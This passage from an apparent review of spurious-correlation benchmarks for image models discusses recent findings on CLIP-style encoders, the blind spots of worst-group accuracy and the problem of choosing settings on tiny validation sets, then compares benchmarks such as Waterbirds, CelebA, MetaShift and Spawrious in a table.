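Two papers from 2026 found further differences. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* tested a quick check meant to predict whether masking makes a CLIP model more or less robust. The check was right for 31 of 48 combinations of model and dataset but wrong on MetaShift for all six models. The paper's proposed explanation is that this version of MetaShift has 11 kinds of scene instead of one type of background. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* dropped a measure based on Waterbirds because DINOv2, SigLIP and a third encoder did not seem to pick up the dataset's spurious correlation. But SigLIP 2 clearly did in Zaazou and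 Thomas's linear probes, so the result may depend on the measure.

Papers proposing new mitigation methods still often use the older setup. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, tests its method on Waterbirds, MetaShift and NICO++ with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

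Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group a model classifies correctly, but not how often its predictions of a given class are right. Yang and colleagues found that DFR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 90.4%, but the share of photographs labelled blond that were actually blond fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Across methods, they found that this kind of precision tends to fall as worst-group accuracy rises, though DFR improved both on Waterbirds. Developers need both figures where false alarms can cause harm, as in medicine.

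Relying on worst-group accuracy also means assuming that the images within each group stay much the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably. A repaired model that does well on a group such as "waterbirds on land" may therefore still do badly on a species within it.

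Choosing a method's settings is another source of error. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that some repair methods gave erratic results, most likely because the validation sets had only two images per minority group. A single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points, so the choice of settings depends partly on chance.

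### The benchmarks side by side

Most of these benchmarks test an attribute chosen in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the older ones for covering few tasks and attributes. *Spawrious* goes a little further, using generated photographs of dogs in different landscapes. Some versions link each breed to one background, and others link groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds.

| Benchmark | Images | Who chose the attribute | What a poor result shows | What it does not show |
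|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pasted | Designers | Errors on some combination of bird and background | Whether the background, a preference for one class or wrong labels caused them |
| CelebA | Natural | Researchers, from existing labels | Errors on some combination of hair colour and gender | Whether the model used gender, hair length or make-up |
| UrbanCars | Pasted | Designers | Errors when the background, the second object or both mismatch | Which shortcut matters more, unless someone reports the gaps separately |
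| CounterAnimal | Natural | Designers, with a CLIP model's errors deciding which backgrounds were hard | Lower accuracy against those backgrounds | Whether background, pose, size or camouflage is the cause |
| COVAR | Natural, then edited by a generator | Designers | Errors after a change of background, size or viewpoint | How many errors come from flaws in the editing |
| ImageNet-9 | Pasted | Designers | Answers that depend on the background | Shortcuts within a narrow class, such as feeders for hummingbirds |
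| Spurious ImageNet | Natural | Two people, from features of an ImageNet network | A feature alone can make the model favour a class | How often this happens in ordinary photographs |
| PathoROB | Natural tissue scans | Designers | Embeddings that group tissue by hospital | How many diagnoses a particular classifier gets wrong because of it |
| MM-SpuBench | Existing photographs and drawings | GPT-4V, from CLIP's errors | Wrong answers about images that CLIP found difficult | Whether a shortcut caused them |
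| MetaShift | Natural | Designers | Errors on cats or dogs in some setting | Small differences between methods |
| NICO++ | Natural | Designers | Errors on some combination of object and context | Whether the cause is a shortcut or a lack of training images |
| Spawrious | Generated | Designers | Errors when breeds appear in new landscapes | Whether the model relied on the landscape or confused similar breeds |
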